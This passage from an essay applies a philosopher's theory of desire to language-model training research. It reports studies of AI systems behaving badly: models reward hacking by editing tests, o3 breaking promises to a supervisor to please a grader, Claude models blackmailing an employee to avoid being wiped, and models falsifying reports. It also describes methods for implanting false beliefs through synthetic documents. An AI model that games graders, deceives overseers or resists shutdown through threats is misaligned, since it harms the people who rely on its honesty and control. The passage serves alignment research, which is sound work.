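| Preference after the first round | Other answer mentioned | Told to disregard instructions | Last round halved | 40 opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
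| Democratic | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Neutral | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Republican | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Models that had started out Republican resisted prompts at least as well as those that had been Democratic all along. Their preference would have seemed very firm to someone who only talked to them, but it was the easiest to reverse by changing the weights. The gap in how easily preferences reversed was larger after three rounds of training. Training on 40 opposing examples then flipped 83 percent of the answers of models that had once been Republican, compared with 28 percent for those that had been Democratic after the first round.

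If the last round made a model Democratic, undoing half of that round should bring back some Republican answers, whether or not the old preference had survived in any interesting sense. The 40 examples are better evidence that it survived, because they came from a different set of questions from the one used in the test. They flipped 63 percent of answers in models that preference optimization had turned Democratic, compared with 34 percent in models that went through the same two methods but were Democratic throughout. When a second supervised round had turned the models Democratic, the examples flipped 21 percent of answers, compared with 12 percent in models that were Democratic throughout. A reversed preference was therefore nearly twice as easy to flip as a constant one under either method, but it was much less stable after preference optimization.

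Brandt thought that desires learned very early resist extinction. A model's first round of training is not a close match for childhood, because the models had already learned from an enormous amount of text before it. The first round was also always supervised, with the higher setting, so the earliest training was often the strongest as well. When the second round was supervised too, it could remove the first preference completely, which suggests that the strength of the training mattered more than its order.

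Brandt's claim was also about whether a desire would survive the facts. These models received other people's survey answers, but no facts about taxes, guns or the other topics. A preference that survives many opposing answers may or may not change if the model learns relevant facts.

### Whether training erases a preference or masks it

Animals usually keep the original memory after extinction, and the response can return in a different setting. Several studies from 2026 suggest that fine-tuning can also suppress a behaviour while leaving much of what produced it in place.

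*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) examines networks trained on sequences that follow an artificial grammar. When the researchers fine-tuned a network on sequences that never used some of the rules, it stopped using them. They then retrained it on the original grammar. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the more steps the network needed to recover the missing rules, because fine-tuning had kept making them less probable and retraining had to undo all of that suppression. For the lowest level of the grammar, recovering the rules took longer than learning them from scratch. Networks that seldom use a rule can therefore be in very different states, depending on how long ago they stopped using it.

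Conversely, training can leave a disposition that doesn't show in a model's behaviour. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a first round of fine-tuning was meant to link two behaviours, but afterwards the models showed almost none of either. When the researchers then trained the models on one behaviour, the other appeared too. Models that had skipped the first round learned only the behaviour they were trained on. Testing the models only after the first round would have missed its effect.

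The influence of earlier training may be stored outside the model's weights. Training software keeps running averages of its recent adjustments and uses them in later ones. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) reports that earlier training can leave a trace in these averages that doesn't affect the model's answers at first but emerges during later training on unrelated material. It also cites work by Hu and others in which harmless fine-tuning brought back content that a model seemed to have unlearned.

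However, the return of a behaviour does not prove that the original preference survived. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers edited a model's weights to stop it from refusing requests. Later fine-tuning restored 69 percent of the lost behaviour but scored only 0.010 on a measure of how far it had reversed the edit. The edit was still almost fully in place, so the model must have been refusing by some other means. Similarly, a person who starts smoking again after ten years may have the old craving back or may have acquired a new one.

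Some apparent relapses are effects of the further training itself and would occur without the earlier training. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) studies models trained to stop letting cues in a prompt sway their answers. After 125 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, these models followed cues more often, but the same fine-tuning had a similar effect on the original models, which had never had the corrective training. Once the researchers subtracted that effect, the relapse in one family of models was too small to distinguish from zero. Without this comparison, they might have concluded that the corrective training had only masked the tendency to follow cues.

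Which behaviour returns may also depend on the situation, as it does when an animal goes back to the place where it was first trained. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding contrasting examples to a model's training data can make the model show a behaviour only under a particular condition, even when the original examples had little effect by themselves.

According to *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025), animals quickly resume an extinguished behaviour when its reward returns, one of several features of animal learning that are hard to reconcile with how neural networks train. The difference now looks smaller, because some of Liu and colleagues' models recovered most of their old answers after training on only forty examples. However, those examples showed the answers directly, whereas an animal gets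 only the reward.

To test whether learning some facts removed a model's preference or only stopped the model from expressing it, researchers would need to retrain the model briefly on the old behaviour and compare it with a similar model that never had the preference. If both took equally long to acquire the preference, that would be some evidence that the facts had removed it.

### Devaluation tests for language-model agents

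None of these experiments show whether a trained behaviour depends on its outcome, which outcome devaluation tests in animals. This matters because a fact about the outcome could change a model's behaviour at once if that behaviour is goal-directed, but perhaps not if it is a habit.

There are reasons to expect either result. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) points out that the reward in training is external to the model and changes its weights directly, without the model needing to represent it. Training could then produce a tendency to act with no record of what the action was for, like the stored value that keeps an overtrained rat pressing a lever. But language models can also reason about consequences. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, showed signs of planning with a model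 of which actions lead to which outcomes.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment to test this. Researchers would reward a language-model agent for giving certain responses to certain cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer. They would then make one of the outcomes worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome no longer has value. As in the animal version, the agent would receive no feedback during the final test.

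The experiment compared two explanations of why people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep responding for outcomes they know to be worthless. If the cause is weak control by goals, the agent should persist after both short and long training, and it should be poor at reporting which response earned which outcome. If the cause is excessive habit, the agent should persist only after long training, and its knowledge of the outcomes should be intact.

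A language model complicates the test because it has read about habits. After long training, it might keep responding only because written accounts of habits usually describe this behavior. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore give an untrained copy a written account of the training and see whether it behaved the same way. They put more weight on a second test, in which researchers would switch off the pathway in the network that links the cue to the response. If habit was the cause, the model should then start taking the lost value into account. This test is possible only if researchers can find such a pathway and separate it from the parts of the network that handle goals.

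Schulz and Scheuber report no results from this experiment. The closest result for a reward-trained network comes from a navigation system without language. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) built an agent from two networks, one of which they kept as simple as possible. During training, a cue told the agent which of two places to go to, and it indicated one place more often than the other. The full agent followed the cue. When the researchers disabled the more complex network, the agent ignored the cue and always went to the more frequent destination, roughly as it would from habit.

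For language models, the closest evidence concerns whether they keep pursuing a goal after a better one becomes available. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, switched goals in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each. People and several other models switched often enough for the researchers to estimate how strongly they favoured their current goal. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 first encountered these goals during the task, so long training on them cannot explain its persistence.

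## Changing a model's beliefs and observing what it pursues

Anna could learn what plumbers do all day without anyone rewarding her for liking plumbing. For a comparable test, researchers have to change a language model's beliefs without showing it how to act. The closest method so far is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers can then check whether the model pursues anything different.

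### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used the method to give models 24 false beliefs, usually one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

The researchers first write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences. A language model then proposes types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and ideas for particular documents of each type. It drafts and revises the documents, producing 40,000 of about 500 tokens each, where a token is a word or part of a word. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the target model to predict the text of these documents, much as its developers first trained it on ordinary text.

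A model trained only in this way tends to bring up the claim when answering unrelated questions. Slocum and colleagues therefore mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and begin each synthetic document with a short tag, so that the model learns to bring up the claim mainly after the tag.

This training doesn't give the model tasks or reward its answers. If the model later writes software for an oven that heats to 450°F, it is applying the claim to a task it wasn't trained on. If its goals also changed, the new belief would more likely be the cause than if the model had been trained on example answers.

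Brandt allowed only information that science or public evidence supports, which rules out most of these claims because they are false. But a false belief can still show how a goal responds to belief. Hume's man would stop longing for the fruit even if someone had convinced him, wrongly, that it tasted bad.

### How deep the beliefs go

A model might repeat a claim without using it. Slocum and colleagues therefore checked whether a model applies the claim in other tasks, whether it sticks to the claim when challenged, and whether the network's internal activity for the claim resembles its activity for true statements.

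Most of their tests used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. After fine-tuning, the model used the new claims when it wrote code and estimated quantities that depended on them, such as what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense weakened the beliefs only slightly. When a second model pointed out contradictions in four-turn debates, the fine-tuned model often argued back with details from the invented world. Beliefs set by a prompt also spread to related tasks, but the model gave them up under this kind of pressure.

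Longer reasoning made little difference. In one example, a fine-tuned version of the reasoning model Qwen3-32B considered both oven temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F is common advice, and still chose 450°F.

The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Ordinary probes mostly classified the new claims as true. Stricter probes, trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed every claim about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events.

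The method is less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. A model trained on this claim used the cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The belief depended on the situation, as Anna's dislike did. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training predicted fairly well how deeply it would hold the belief afterward (r² near 0.6 on most measures).

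If a model seems to keep its goal after being given a surprising fact, researchers need to check that it believes the fact in the situation where they test the goal. Otherwise, the model may have kept its goal only because it wasn't convinced.

### Consistency, credibility and repetition

Slocum and colleagues also tested which features of the documents matter. They started with a poor set that contained vague passages, contradictions and placeholders instead of names, and had a language model revise it for one quality at a time. Revising the documents to agree with the description of the invented world, or to state its claims more directly, produced much stronger beliefs. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

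In another test, the researchers attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody, and the beliefs were equally strong each time. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic.

Earlier research had suggested that models learn to give more weight to sources that look reliable. The result here probably differs because this kind of training makes each document's words more probable, whoever the author is supposed to be. The adjustments to the model's weights accumulate if all the documents give 450°F and partly cancel if some give another temperature. No separate step discounts an unreliable source, though a model could learn to discount one if that helped it predict text. This result is convenient for testing Brandt's theory, because he excluded the prestige of other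 people from cognitive psychotherapy.

Both procedures require repetition, but for different purposes. A smoker in cognitive psychotherapy already accepts the facts and repeats them to weaken a desire, whereas a model needs repetition to acquire the belief, typically between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Training on 40,000 documents is therefore more like the evidence that first convinced the smoker than like his months of reflection afterward. Brandt's theory would predict that further repetition, once the model is convinced, could change what it pursues. Slocum and colleagues measured only beliefs, so their results don't test this prediction.

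The variety of the documents also mattered. When all 40,000 were paraphrases of a single description, models answered direct questions about the claim just as well but applied it much less in indirect tasks. Variety also makes extinction more durable in people, so Brandt might have done well to ask for it too.

### Opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers intended, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. The second tendency, called reward-seeking, is hard to detect because the two kinds of model behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

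*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow the grader or the developers by teaching them that the two want different things. At first the researchers taught a model about only one party's preference, but the model assumed everyone shared it. For example, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leaders and then gave it documents about an invented European law requiring a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leaders must support the law.

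The final design uses two copies of the same model. One copy learns that the grader prefers one behavior and that another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. If the copies behave differently, the direction of the difference indicates which party the model follows.

The documents describe only what each party wants. If they had also described AI systems obeying the grader, the model might have imitated those systems. In early trials with the tag and the web pages that Slocum and colleagues had used, models answered direct questions about the new claims correctly but often failed to use them while working on a task. The researchers therefore left out both, and the claims came up more readily. Brandt asked for vividness for a similar reason.

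Most of the experiments concern trivial points of programming style, such as whether code builds a list in a single expression or in a loop. To check that the method works, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. The copy trained to please the grader used single expressions 81 percentage points more often when the grader wanted them and users wanted loops than when the preferences were reversed. The method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please in nearly every comparison, but the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, possibly because the original model already did.

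Højmark and colleagues then tested four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it disagreed with users, OpenAI's leaders or the European law. When two of the other parties disagreed, the results changed comparatively little between versions, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

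The researchers next applied the method to honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders demand honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 trials per condition.

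| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one. For the coding results, Højmark and colleagues express such gaps in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rate that starts near 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. On that scale, the gap is −0.41 − (−1.15), or about 0.7, in the early version and 1.90 − (−2.31), or about 4.2, in the late one.

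The late version broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing as it had before seeing any of the documents, so nearly all the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In the early version, both beliefs reduced promise-breaking, probably because all the documents discuss honesty and so bring it to mind.

In one trial, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders consider any broken commitment a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests and fail an unfinished task, so it made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model can avoid bad consequences only by falsifying regulatory reports, also produced a large gap in the late version and a small one in the early version.

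The last experiment used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Both had learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests, a trick that the synthetic documents never mention. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted an average of 86 percentage points toward the grader's preferred way of building lists, compared with 33 for the original model. The cheating version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 shifted 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

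### The same goal under different beliefs

The two copies of late o3 began with identical weights, so they began with the same goals, whatever those were. They behaved as one would expect if both kept pursuing the grader's approval and differed only in how they expected to get it. On this reading, the copy that kept its promises valued honesty as the investor valued shares in Megamotors, only for as long as it seemed to help it get what it wanted.

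Learning what the grader rewards may instead have made one copy value honesty for its own sake. This is less likely, because both copies learned that someone important wanted honesty, and learning this had much more effect when that person was the grader. Researchers could test this explanation by training the honest copy on further documents in which the grader has changed its criteria. If the copy went back to breaking promises, its honesty had depended on the grader's approval.

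The difference between early and late o3 is better evidence that a goal changed, because the model's behavior came to depend far more on the grader over the course of training. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results. The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which uses the kind of outside reward that Brandt excluded. In this study, reward seems to have changed the model's goal, while information changed only how the model pursued it. The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

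Approval may not be the model's final goal either. Højmark and colleagues distinguish terminal reward-seeking, in which a model seeks approval for its own sake, from instrumental reward-seeking, in which it seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. Their measure cannot separate the two, because in both cases the model does what it thinks the grader will reward.

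Brandt's test for an intrinsic desire, which sets consequences aside, suggests a way to tell why a model seeks a grader's approval. Researchers could teach the model that the grader's scores no longer affect its training or anything else. It should then stop following the grader if it sought approval only as protection, and continue if it sought approval for its own sake. The model might also continue out of habit, so this test would work best together with the devaluation tests that Schulz and Scheuber proposed.

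### Ethical advice, a constitution and stories

Other training on documents and conversations has changed models' behavior in situations very different from the training. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads company emails showing that the employee about to wipe it is having an affair. Models sometimes threatened to expose him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of correcting this, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

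Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced similar dilemmas and behaved well. The rate of misbehavior, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 percent. The researchers then generated new responses using instructions that encouraged the model to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training on the responses. In these transcripts the AI behaved just as well but was more likely to give ethical reasons. Training on the best set reduced misbehavior to about 3 percent.

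Next they trained the model on conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude's only role is to give thoughtful advice. The user could achieve a reasonable aim by breaking a rule or evading oversight. After 3 million tokens of these conversations, misbehavior fell to roughly 1 percent, about as low as after 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader audit of its behavior.

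Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document fine-tuning. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Others were stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. None of the stories focused on blackmail or the other tests, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. In experiments on a small model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

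These results look more like a change of ends than the o3 results do. Nobody had told the models that a grader's criteria had changed, and learning to advise other people changed how a model acted when its own survival was at stake.

But the models may not have had a settled goal of survival for the training to change. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters in science fiction often do. In one test, misbehavior was considerably more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, the training stories may have worked by changing what the model expects an AI character to do.

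Højmark and colleagues warn that alignment training may teach a reward-seeking model what graders want in certain situations without changing its preferences. To find out whether this happened to Claude, researchers could give two copies of the trained model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards blackmail. If the two copies refused to blackmail equally often, their refusals would not depend on expecting the grader's approval.

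### Information or instruction in values

Even if the training changed what Claude pursues, Brandt would not accept most of that training as cognitive psychotherapy, because it relies on evaluative language. A model rewrote each example answer in the advice conversations to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without this rewriting, training reduced misbehavior only from 22 percent to 19 percent. Almost all of the improvement therefore depended on bringing the answers into line with Anthropic's values.

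The documents about the constitution are harder to classify. Kutasov and colleagues tried several framings, including what Anthropic wants Claude to be like, what Claude tends to be like and what Claude prefers. The first could be a plain report of a company's wishes, which Brandt might allow. The others are unusual as information because the model that learns them will produce Claude's behavior. A child who often hears that she is generous may start to share, so repeating the statement may make it true. Anna's reading about boilers doesn't affect whether what she reads is true. Højmark and colleagues kept descriptions of models' behavior out of their documents for a related reason.

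Models that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less. This correlation doesn't show whether knowing the constitution reduced blackmail, because a model that has seen more of these documents has also seen more descriptions of an AI behaving well. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so some of what they learned apparently remained knowledge about a character.

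Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns by changing the stated reason for a behavior. Developers sometimes reward behavior they don't want, such as cheating on tests, because their grader fails to detect it. To inoculate the model, they add an instruction during training that requests or permits the behavior, then leave the instruction out when the model is in use. Monte MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat usually became misaligned in other ways too, but that this largely stopped when the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, even though the models still learned to cheat.

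Here the rewarded behavior is the same with or without the instruction, so the stated reason must account for the difference. This still differs somewhat from what Brandt had in mind. He was asking whether facts could remove a desire a person already has, whereas permission to cheat is partly a value judgment and affects which dispositions form during training. The method is also only a partial remedy. Højmark and colleagues note that it can still generalize badly, and they cite 2026 research on how common fixes can hide misalignment until a particular cue appears.

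Kutasov and colleagues found that an instruction could also make training on good behavior more effective. They trained the model on responses in which it behaved well, and misbehavior fell further when those responses followed a prompt urging it to stop at nothing. Perhaps the model learned more from behaving well when the prompt pushed it toward misbehavior.

How widely these changes apply is uncertain. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. For example, in the blackmail experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models with broader training. A change that appears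 only in a few contexts is weak evidence of a changed goal, since goals affect behavior across varied circumstances.

A model's written reasoning may not show what the model is pursuing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. A model could therefore pursue approval without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

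### An experiment with facts alone

None of these studies trained a model on purely factual documents and then measured a change in a final goal. Slocum and colleagues taught models facts but measured their beliefs rather than their goals. The documents in the o3 experiments were about how to win approval, so a model that wanted approval could use them without wanting approval any less. Kutasov and colleagues changed behavior more widely, but their training material was full of statements about values.

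The missing experiment could start with the copy of gpt-oss-120b that Højmark and colleagues trained to please the grader. Its goal is known, and the researchers edited its training examples to present pleasing the grader as an end in itself. New documents would provide the kind of facts that Anna and the man who wants fame faced. The documents might describe how the model's preference for pleasing the grader came from a small set of edited transcripts, or how the grader works and how often its scores differ from experienced programmers' judgments.

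The documents would contain no praise or blame, no accounts of how other AI systems responded to such facts, and nothing about what the grader will reward next. A second copy of the model would be trained on the same number of documents about an unrelated subject, because any fine-tuning might weaken the goal a little.

Researchers would then measure how strongly each copy sides with the grader. If the first copy sided with it much less than the second did across many kinds of task, the facts would have weakened either the goal or its expression. Briefly retraining the first copy on its old goal could help researchers tell which, as with other masked preferences.

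However, a planted goal may be unusually easy to remove. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the small amount of training they used produced surface patterns rather than deep preferences. The late version of o3 would be a harder test, because it developed its reward-seeking over a long run of reinforcement learning.

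## Facts and arguments given to a model in conversation

Someone could also tell the grader-pleasing copy of gpt-oss-120b, in a conversation, where its preference came from. That would take much less work than generating thousands of documents, and would be closer to how Anna might learn about plumbing. But a conversation normally affects a model only while it lasts, and most of the experiments so far have mixed information with pressure or argument.

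### What a fact in the context can change

How likely a model is to give a particular answer depends on three things:

P(answer | question, context, weights)

A conversation changes a model's context but not its weights. If the model reads that its preference for pleasing the grader came from a small set of edited transcripts, it uses that sentence in computing every later word, but a new conversation starts without it. The model's old behavior then returns immediately and completely, whereas an animal's extinguished response may recover slowly or only in certain places.

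Whenever Anna reflects on plumbing, she changes the brain that dislikes it. Her aversion may return when she sees her cousin's van, but she still remembers the winter in her study, and her next attempt can build on it. If a model went over the same facts every evening in a new conversation, it would keep nothing from the earlier evenings. Repetition could help only within a single conversation, where it adds more text for the model to take into account.

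Brandt's two definitions may then give different results. A model might drop a goal whenever the facts are in its context, but have the goal again the next day. That goal fails the 1970 test, which requires it to survive vivid awareness of the facts. It passes the 1979 test, which requires it to survive cognitive psychotherapy, if surviving means lasting beyond the procedure.

A revision can outlast the conversation if someone stores it. Some assistants save notes and insert them into later conversations. This brings the fact back without changing the model's weights, and deleting the notes ends the effect. Developers can also train the model on the transcript, which does change the weights, but what lasts depends on what the model learns from that training.

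### Following a fact without believing it

A model may use a fact in its context without believing it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger placed false facts in a tagged part of the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never named the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

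The original model, Qwen3-8B, met this standard in 9 percent of responses to simple questions. When it went along with a fact, it almost always mentioned where the fact had come from. Sutradhar and Roger then fine-tuned it on documents about many false facts, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document. After training on 100 facts, the model met the standard in 65 percent of responses about facts outside the fine-tuning data. After training on 10,000 facts, it did so in 86 percent. It still gave up these beliefs more easily when challenged than models fine-tuned on documents about a single fact did.

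The facts Brandt would use are true, so a model should have less reason to reject them. But a model has little information for checking a claim about its own training. Qwen also had little information for checking invented events dated after its original training, and even the specially trained versions tended to attribute those events to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim to have made a model believe facts about its own situation, because a model may act on such a fact merely to go along with the prompt.

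### Thinking again without new facts

Brandt's smoker already knows the facts and goes over them again. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared what people and five language models gain from reviewing their own answers. Participants answered a question, then saw it again with their earlier answer, which they could change. They received no new information.

The three tasks were guessing a film reviewer's rating from 1 to 10 after reading the review, matching an answer to a mathematics problem with the reasoning behind it, and answering questions about the timing of events. People improved at all three. On average, their squared error on the ratings fell by 17.8 percent, and their accuracy rose by 6.0 percent on the mathematics task and 4.7 percent on the timing task. All five models got worse at guessing ratings, by between 5.1 and 29.2 percent. Their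 results on the other two tasks changed little, ranging from a loss of 3.0 percent to a gain of 2.2 percent.

The models did worse on the ratings partly because the instructions asked them to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. When Tao and colleagues told them to revise only if they found a specific error, the drop was smaller but didn't disappear. The five models are now old, though two models from the GPT-5 series showed a similar pattern. Tao and colleagues conclude that a model with no outside information mostly generates another answer instead of correcting the first.

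These tasks have correct answers and desires may not, so the results don't show that people revise their desires well, or that any revision lasts. They do suggest a risk in testing Brandt's theory on models. A model that reviews familiar facts and then acts differently may only have produced another response it was already likely to give.

### Stated values and behavior

Asking a model what it values is the easiest way to look for a changed goal, but the answer may be a poor guide to what the model does. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) collected 4,941 dilemmas in which someone asks for advice. For each one, a model selected which of ten broad values, such as security or achievement, the advice should encourage. It then wrote the advice, and another model labelled the values the advice encouraged.

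Four models scored between 0.44 and 0.48 when they answered directly, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random labels score about 0.30. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, three scored about 0.04 lower and the fourth, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.02 higher. The judging model's labels did not always match human annotators' labels, which probably lowered all the scores somewhat.

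Reasoning made models' choices more consistent in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model then chose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. If it preferred one version to an alternative, it should also have preferred any better version to that alternative. GPT-5.4 chose consistently across all seven versions in 41.3 percent of comparisons with reasoning turned off and 58.6 percent with it on. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini rose from 54.1 to 74.3 percent.

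The two results are compatible, since a model could rank outcomes more consistently after reasoning and still give advice that doesn't match its stated values. Ajayi and colleagues also used a strict test, in which a single small dip counts as a failure. Still, many of these preferences were unstable before anyone gave the model a reason to change them, and a researcher could easily mistake that instability for the effect of a fact.

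Some stated values are more stable. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts over 54 runs. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations, and either saved it for its successor or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model had no assigned aim, and in others its aim was to make itself happier or better.

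For every model, clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs, usually from the first version on. One GPT-4o run kept these terms through more than 100 versions. Other terms appeared and disappeared, and 22 of the 54 runs dropped at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty after including it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut its prompt to eight words.

Stroganov warns that stable stated values don't guarantee stable behavior. When a judge compared answers written under successive versions of GPT-4o's prompt, it found no reliable difference in any of 20 comparisons, although GPT-4o had described its revisions as major advances. Each model also used the same weights for every version and received no new facts, so the stability of its stated values shows what it tends to write about itself but gives very little evidence about whether information would change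 what it pursues.

### Claims that models gave up under pressure

In other experiments, someone tries hard to change the model's mind. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five claims that a model should be very reluctant to abandon: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is not flat, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened and that Barcelona is not the capital of Spain. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026.

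The researchers challenged each claim using up to 20 conversational strategies. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model only repeats its training data and can't verify any of it, exploited its earlier concessions, and criticized the way it was arguing. None of the strategies involved evidence against the particular claim. Every model eventually abandoned each of the five claims, either endorsing a falsehood or suspending judgment. Appeals to friendship and trust were enough for the older models, which typically gave in after three to eight turns. One user asked DeepSeek Reasoner whether it would "hide behind your training data like a shield", and it agreed that the Earth is flat. Some newer models resisted such appeals but gave in to the skeptical arguments.

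This happened in at least one of five runs for each model and claim, so the study shows that these models can give in, but not how often they do. Its descriptions of the method also conflict on whether a dialogue stopped when the model gave in or continued for all 20 turns, so it's hard to tell how long a reversal lasted. A person might say, "I can't answer your argument, but two and two still make four." Sokol and colleagues report that no model answered this way at the point where it gave in, but they didn't put people through the same conversation.

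Values can shift in conversation too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues had one model try to persuade another over ten rounds, on moral dilemmas and on requests that raise safety concerns. The persuader used information, social norms, appeals to values, empathy or the views of high-status people. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7 percent of cases when the persuader used information and in 60.8 to 65.7 percent with the other techniques. Its behavior, such as which tool it chose for a task, changed in 40 to 44 percent of cases, with no significant difference between techniques. Its stated positions shifted early, while its behavior kept changing as the conversation went on.

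Geng and colleagues also tested whether models change their answers after reading without a persuader. Models read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures and then answered survey questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its answers, and GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent. To see whether specific information was responsible, the researchers masked the sentences most closely related to each question, but this had no consistent effect. After conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 83 to 90 percent of the cases chosen for this analysis, whether the researchers masked 10 sentences or 200.

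Geng and colleagues infer that a text's general slant matters more than the particular facts in it. The evidence for this is thin, because each percentage came from about 30 answers, and giving Grok 4 only the 50 most relevant sentences also changed 90 percent of its answers. Those sentences may have been enough to change its answers without being necessary.

Brandt would exclude much of this evidence. Cognitive psychotherapy doesn't allow the use of another person's prestige or evaluative language, which rules out the views of high-status people, appeals to values and most appeals to norms. It also rules out asking a model to trust the user as a friend. The skeptical arguments that Sokol and colleagues used are harder to classify, because a language model did learn what it knows from data. But that fact counts equally against everything the model says. Brandt required that a relevant fact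 not affect every desire alike, and a similar rule for beliefs would exclude it. Only the information condition and the reading come close to what Brandt meant, and even in those, a persuader or a political author had chosen the facts to support a conclusion.

### Facts, pressure or imitation

If the grader-pleasing model reads about its training and then stops siding with the grader, it may be responding to the facts or yielding to a user who seems to want it to change. It may also be following a common pattern in human writing, in which someone learns an uncomfortable truth and has a change of heart. These explanations predict different results when researchers alter the conversation.

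| Alteration | Responding to facts | Yielding to pressure | Imitating people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user urges a change but gives no facts | Little revision | Revision | Revision if people usually give in |
| The facts point one way and the user the other | Follows the facts | Follows the user | Follows whichever usually moves people |
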